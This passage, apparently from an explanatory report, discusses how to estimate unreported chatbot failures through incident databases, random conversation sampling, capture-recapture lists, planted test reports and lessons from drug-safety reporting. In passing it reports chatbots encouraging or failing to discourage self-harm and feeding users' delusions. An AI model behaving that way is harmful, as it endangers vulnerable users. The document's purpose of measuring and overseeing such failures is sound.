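The chatbot is no worse in the last column, but anyone who counts posts would think failures had doubled. A company that knew the original percentages could multiply 30 posts by 333 to recover the original figure of about 10,000 failures. If it used the same multiplier after the habit changed, it would estimate 20,000. Such a change may explain part of the rise the London study found among its 698 incidents.

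Users also notice some failures more often than others. Suppose a chatbot puts Thai characters into 10,000 English answers and invents a date in 10,000 others. Users notice 90% of the Thai characters but only 3% of the invented dates, and publish 1% of what they notice. They will publish 90 posts about Thai characters and three about dates, so a developer that sets its priorities by counting posts will neglect the dates.

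### What news coverage leaves out

Public incident databases rely mainly on the press, which prefers surprising or controversial stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the press are submitted to the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from articles in English. The database's contents also depend heavily on what a few people read. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%.

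Harms that develop slowly rarely make news on a particular day. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* notes that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to include harm that builds up over months.

Changes in public attention can distort trends in reported failures. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Under-reporting is probably much the larger problem, according to the paper.

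*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, has the same bias as METR's, because its counts depend on who publishes failures. A customer who chose the developer with the fewest entries might be choosing the most secretive one.

Mengesha and colleagues show how many failures might go unreported. They looked for cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, of which only six described individual people. The OECD's monitor had 77, but only three separate events remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The researchers estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations that year in which a chatbot responded in this way.

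The two counts measure different things, because a poor response often causes no known injury and so never makes the news. The 4 million is also probably much too high, because the researchers took the rate of poor responses from tests that OpenAI had built around conversations its models handled badly. Even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the actual number would be 40,000 conversations.

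Their method is more useful for trends. They estimated that conversations about self-harm tripled between 2024 and 2025 while poor responses rose only 1.7-fold, so the chatbots became safer per conversation even though the total number of poor responses grew. This conclusion depends on the errors being similar in both years. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put the chance that it was right at only 59%.

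### Reading a random sample

A company can estimate its failures without relying on complaints by having people read randomly chosen conversations. Suppose it has a million conversations a day, and reviewers read 1,000 of them and find no failures. As with 1,000 reruns of a published log without a failure, this rules out only failure rates above about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), so there could still be up to about 3,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to 30 a day, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 conversations without finding a failure.

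Reviewers can use their time better by reading more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's million daily conversations are very long, and reviewers read 500 of these and find 25 failures. At that 5% rate, the 10,000 long conversations each day contain about 500 failures. A random sample of 1,000 from all conversations would include only about ten long ones, with a 60% chance that none of the ten contained a failure. Reviewers still need to sample the other conversations, because even a low failure rate among them could mean more than 500 failures a day.

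Reviewers may also miss failures in the conversations they read. If they spot only half, the limit in the first example doubles to 6,000 a day. To find failures that develop gradually, reviewers should sample users rather than single conversations and read each user's whole history.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging and releasing one catch, then counting the tagged fish in a second. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the reasoning, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same method for two inspectors looking for faulty goods.

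A company can treat user reports and public posts as its two catches. Suppose it has 120 failures from reports and 80 from posts, with 12 on both lists. Reports caught 12 of the 80 published failures, or 15%. If they caught 15% of all failures, the total is 120 / 0.15 = 800. In general,

total = (failures on list A × failures on list B) / failures on both lists.

The two lists contain 188 different failures, so another 612 would be missing from both. Because the overlap is only 12, chance alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 500 to 1,400.

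The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every failure is equally likely to appear on a given list. Striking failures violate these assumptions because users are more likely both to report and to post them. Suppose there are 5,050 failures, 50 striking and 5,000 dull. Users report 25 of the striking ones and post 22, with 11 on both lists. They report 95 of the dull ones and post 58, with one on both lists. The totals are again 120 reported, 80 posted and 12 on both lists, so the formula still gives 800, which is less than a sixth of the true number.

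The estimate can also be too high. Some users may post a screenshot instead of filing a report, and staff may fail to match a cropped screenshot to an anonymous complaint. If staff found only six of the 12 matches, the estimate would double to 1,600.

Estimating striking and dull failures separately helps. Replacing one of the lists with failures from a random sample of conversations helps more, because a random sample doesn't favour striking cases. With two lists from users, the method can't count failures that no user noticed, because these could not have reached either list.

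### Planting test reports

A company can also test how many complaints it loses after users send them. It writes, say, 200 realistic reports, sends them through the ordinary channels and counts how many reach the right team. If 50 do, the intake system delivers 25% of reports, so a team that received 150 real reports in the same month could estimate that users had sent about 600.

The test reports should include kinds that staff are likely to misfile, such as reports in other languages, reports about a deployer's chatbot, and reports from happy users who say the assistant has revealed a secret about the universe. Allan Brooks's emails would be a good model for another. The company should publish results for each channel and type, because a good average can hide a channel that loses every report.

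Support staff may recognise a test and handle it with unusual care, so testers should vary the wording and use ordinary accounts. Someone in charge of the crisis team needs to know about the test in advance so that a fictional emergency doesn't delay help for a real person. The company can't learn about users who never complained from the results, but it can learn whether it has few reports because users are silent or because its own staff lose them.

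### What drug safety can teach

Medicine has much more experience with voluntary reports. Since 1964, doctors in the UK have used the Yellow Card scheme to report suspected side effects of medicines, and patients can now use it too. A cluster of reports about one medicine alerts the regulator to a possible danger. But the regulator can't use the reports alone to calculate how often the side effect occurs, because it doesn't know how many patients had it and didn't report it.

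A large share of adverse drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an estimate that the UK reporting scheme received reports of at most 10% of reactions. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

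Even severe reactions can go unreported. Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a skin reaction that often kills, but at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Because reporting rates vary this much, no single multiplier can turn reports into a true total, even within medicine, and a chatbot company would have no good reason to apply the 94% figure to its own reports.

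A chatbot company can estimate unreported failures the way researchers measure under-reporting of adverse drug reactions. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 doses used. The company could similarly compare user complaints with the failures that reviewers find in a random sample of conversations. If it receives 15 complaints per million conversations and the sample suggests 1,000 failures per million, users report about 1.5% of failures.

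The company has an advantage over drug regulators because it knows exactly how many conversations took place on the systems it runs. But a chatbot can change overnight, while a medicine stays much the same for years, so the company would have to measure the reporting rate again after releasing a new model or redesigning the feedback button. Yellow Card reports go to a public regulator that can compare every manufacturer's products, whereas complaints about a chatbot mostly go to the company that runs it, which may have reasons to play them down.

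### Letting outsiders read a sample

Outsiders can't draw a random sample of conversations without access to them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports are the wrong tool for harms too diffuse, private or personal for people to report, and that researchers need surveys and data from the companies instead.

A company could let independent reviewers read a random sample of conversations on its premises, without copying anything, and publish only the totals. The reviewers would have to control the sampling, because a company that chose the conversations could leave out embarrassing ones. They should also publish how many conversations the sample could not cover, such as deleted chats and those under zero data retention.

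Researchers could instead recruit a random panel of users who agree in advance to donate their chats for, say, six months. Unlike the 19 volunteers in the Stanford study of delusional spirals, these people would join before anything had gone wrong. The panel would have to be large, because a failure that affects one user in 1,000 would affect only about five people in a panel of 5,000. Some members would also write more cautiously, knowing that a researcher would read their chats.

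Legislators could require AI companies to give researchers access to chatbot conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to certain data from very large online platforms, and a similar rule for chatbots could set conditions on who reads the conversations and where.

Reading a random sample of chats raises serious privacy objections. Most of the chats come from people who never complained and never asked anyone to read them. As with donated chats, removing names gives these people limited protection, and each additional reader could leak what they wrote. Some users already distrust companies' promises about anonymity. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* said of large companies that "we don't know how they are actually sanitizing the data".

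Asking users for permission answers much of this objection, but it can bias the sample, because someone who believes a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission may well refuse. If its privacy rules allow, the company can check for this by running the same classifier on the chats of people who agreed and people who refused, and publishing both failure rates. If the rates are similar, the people who agreed are probably representative, at least for failures the classifier can detect. Reviewers also need to know in advance what to do if they read a recent conversation in which someone plans suicide.

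Outsiders can sometimes be given access to chats without increasing the number of users whose conversations are read. Google already has people read a subset of consumer chats to check Gemini's answers. Independent reviewers could read part of that subset under the same confidentiality rules, although more strangers would then see those users' words.
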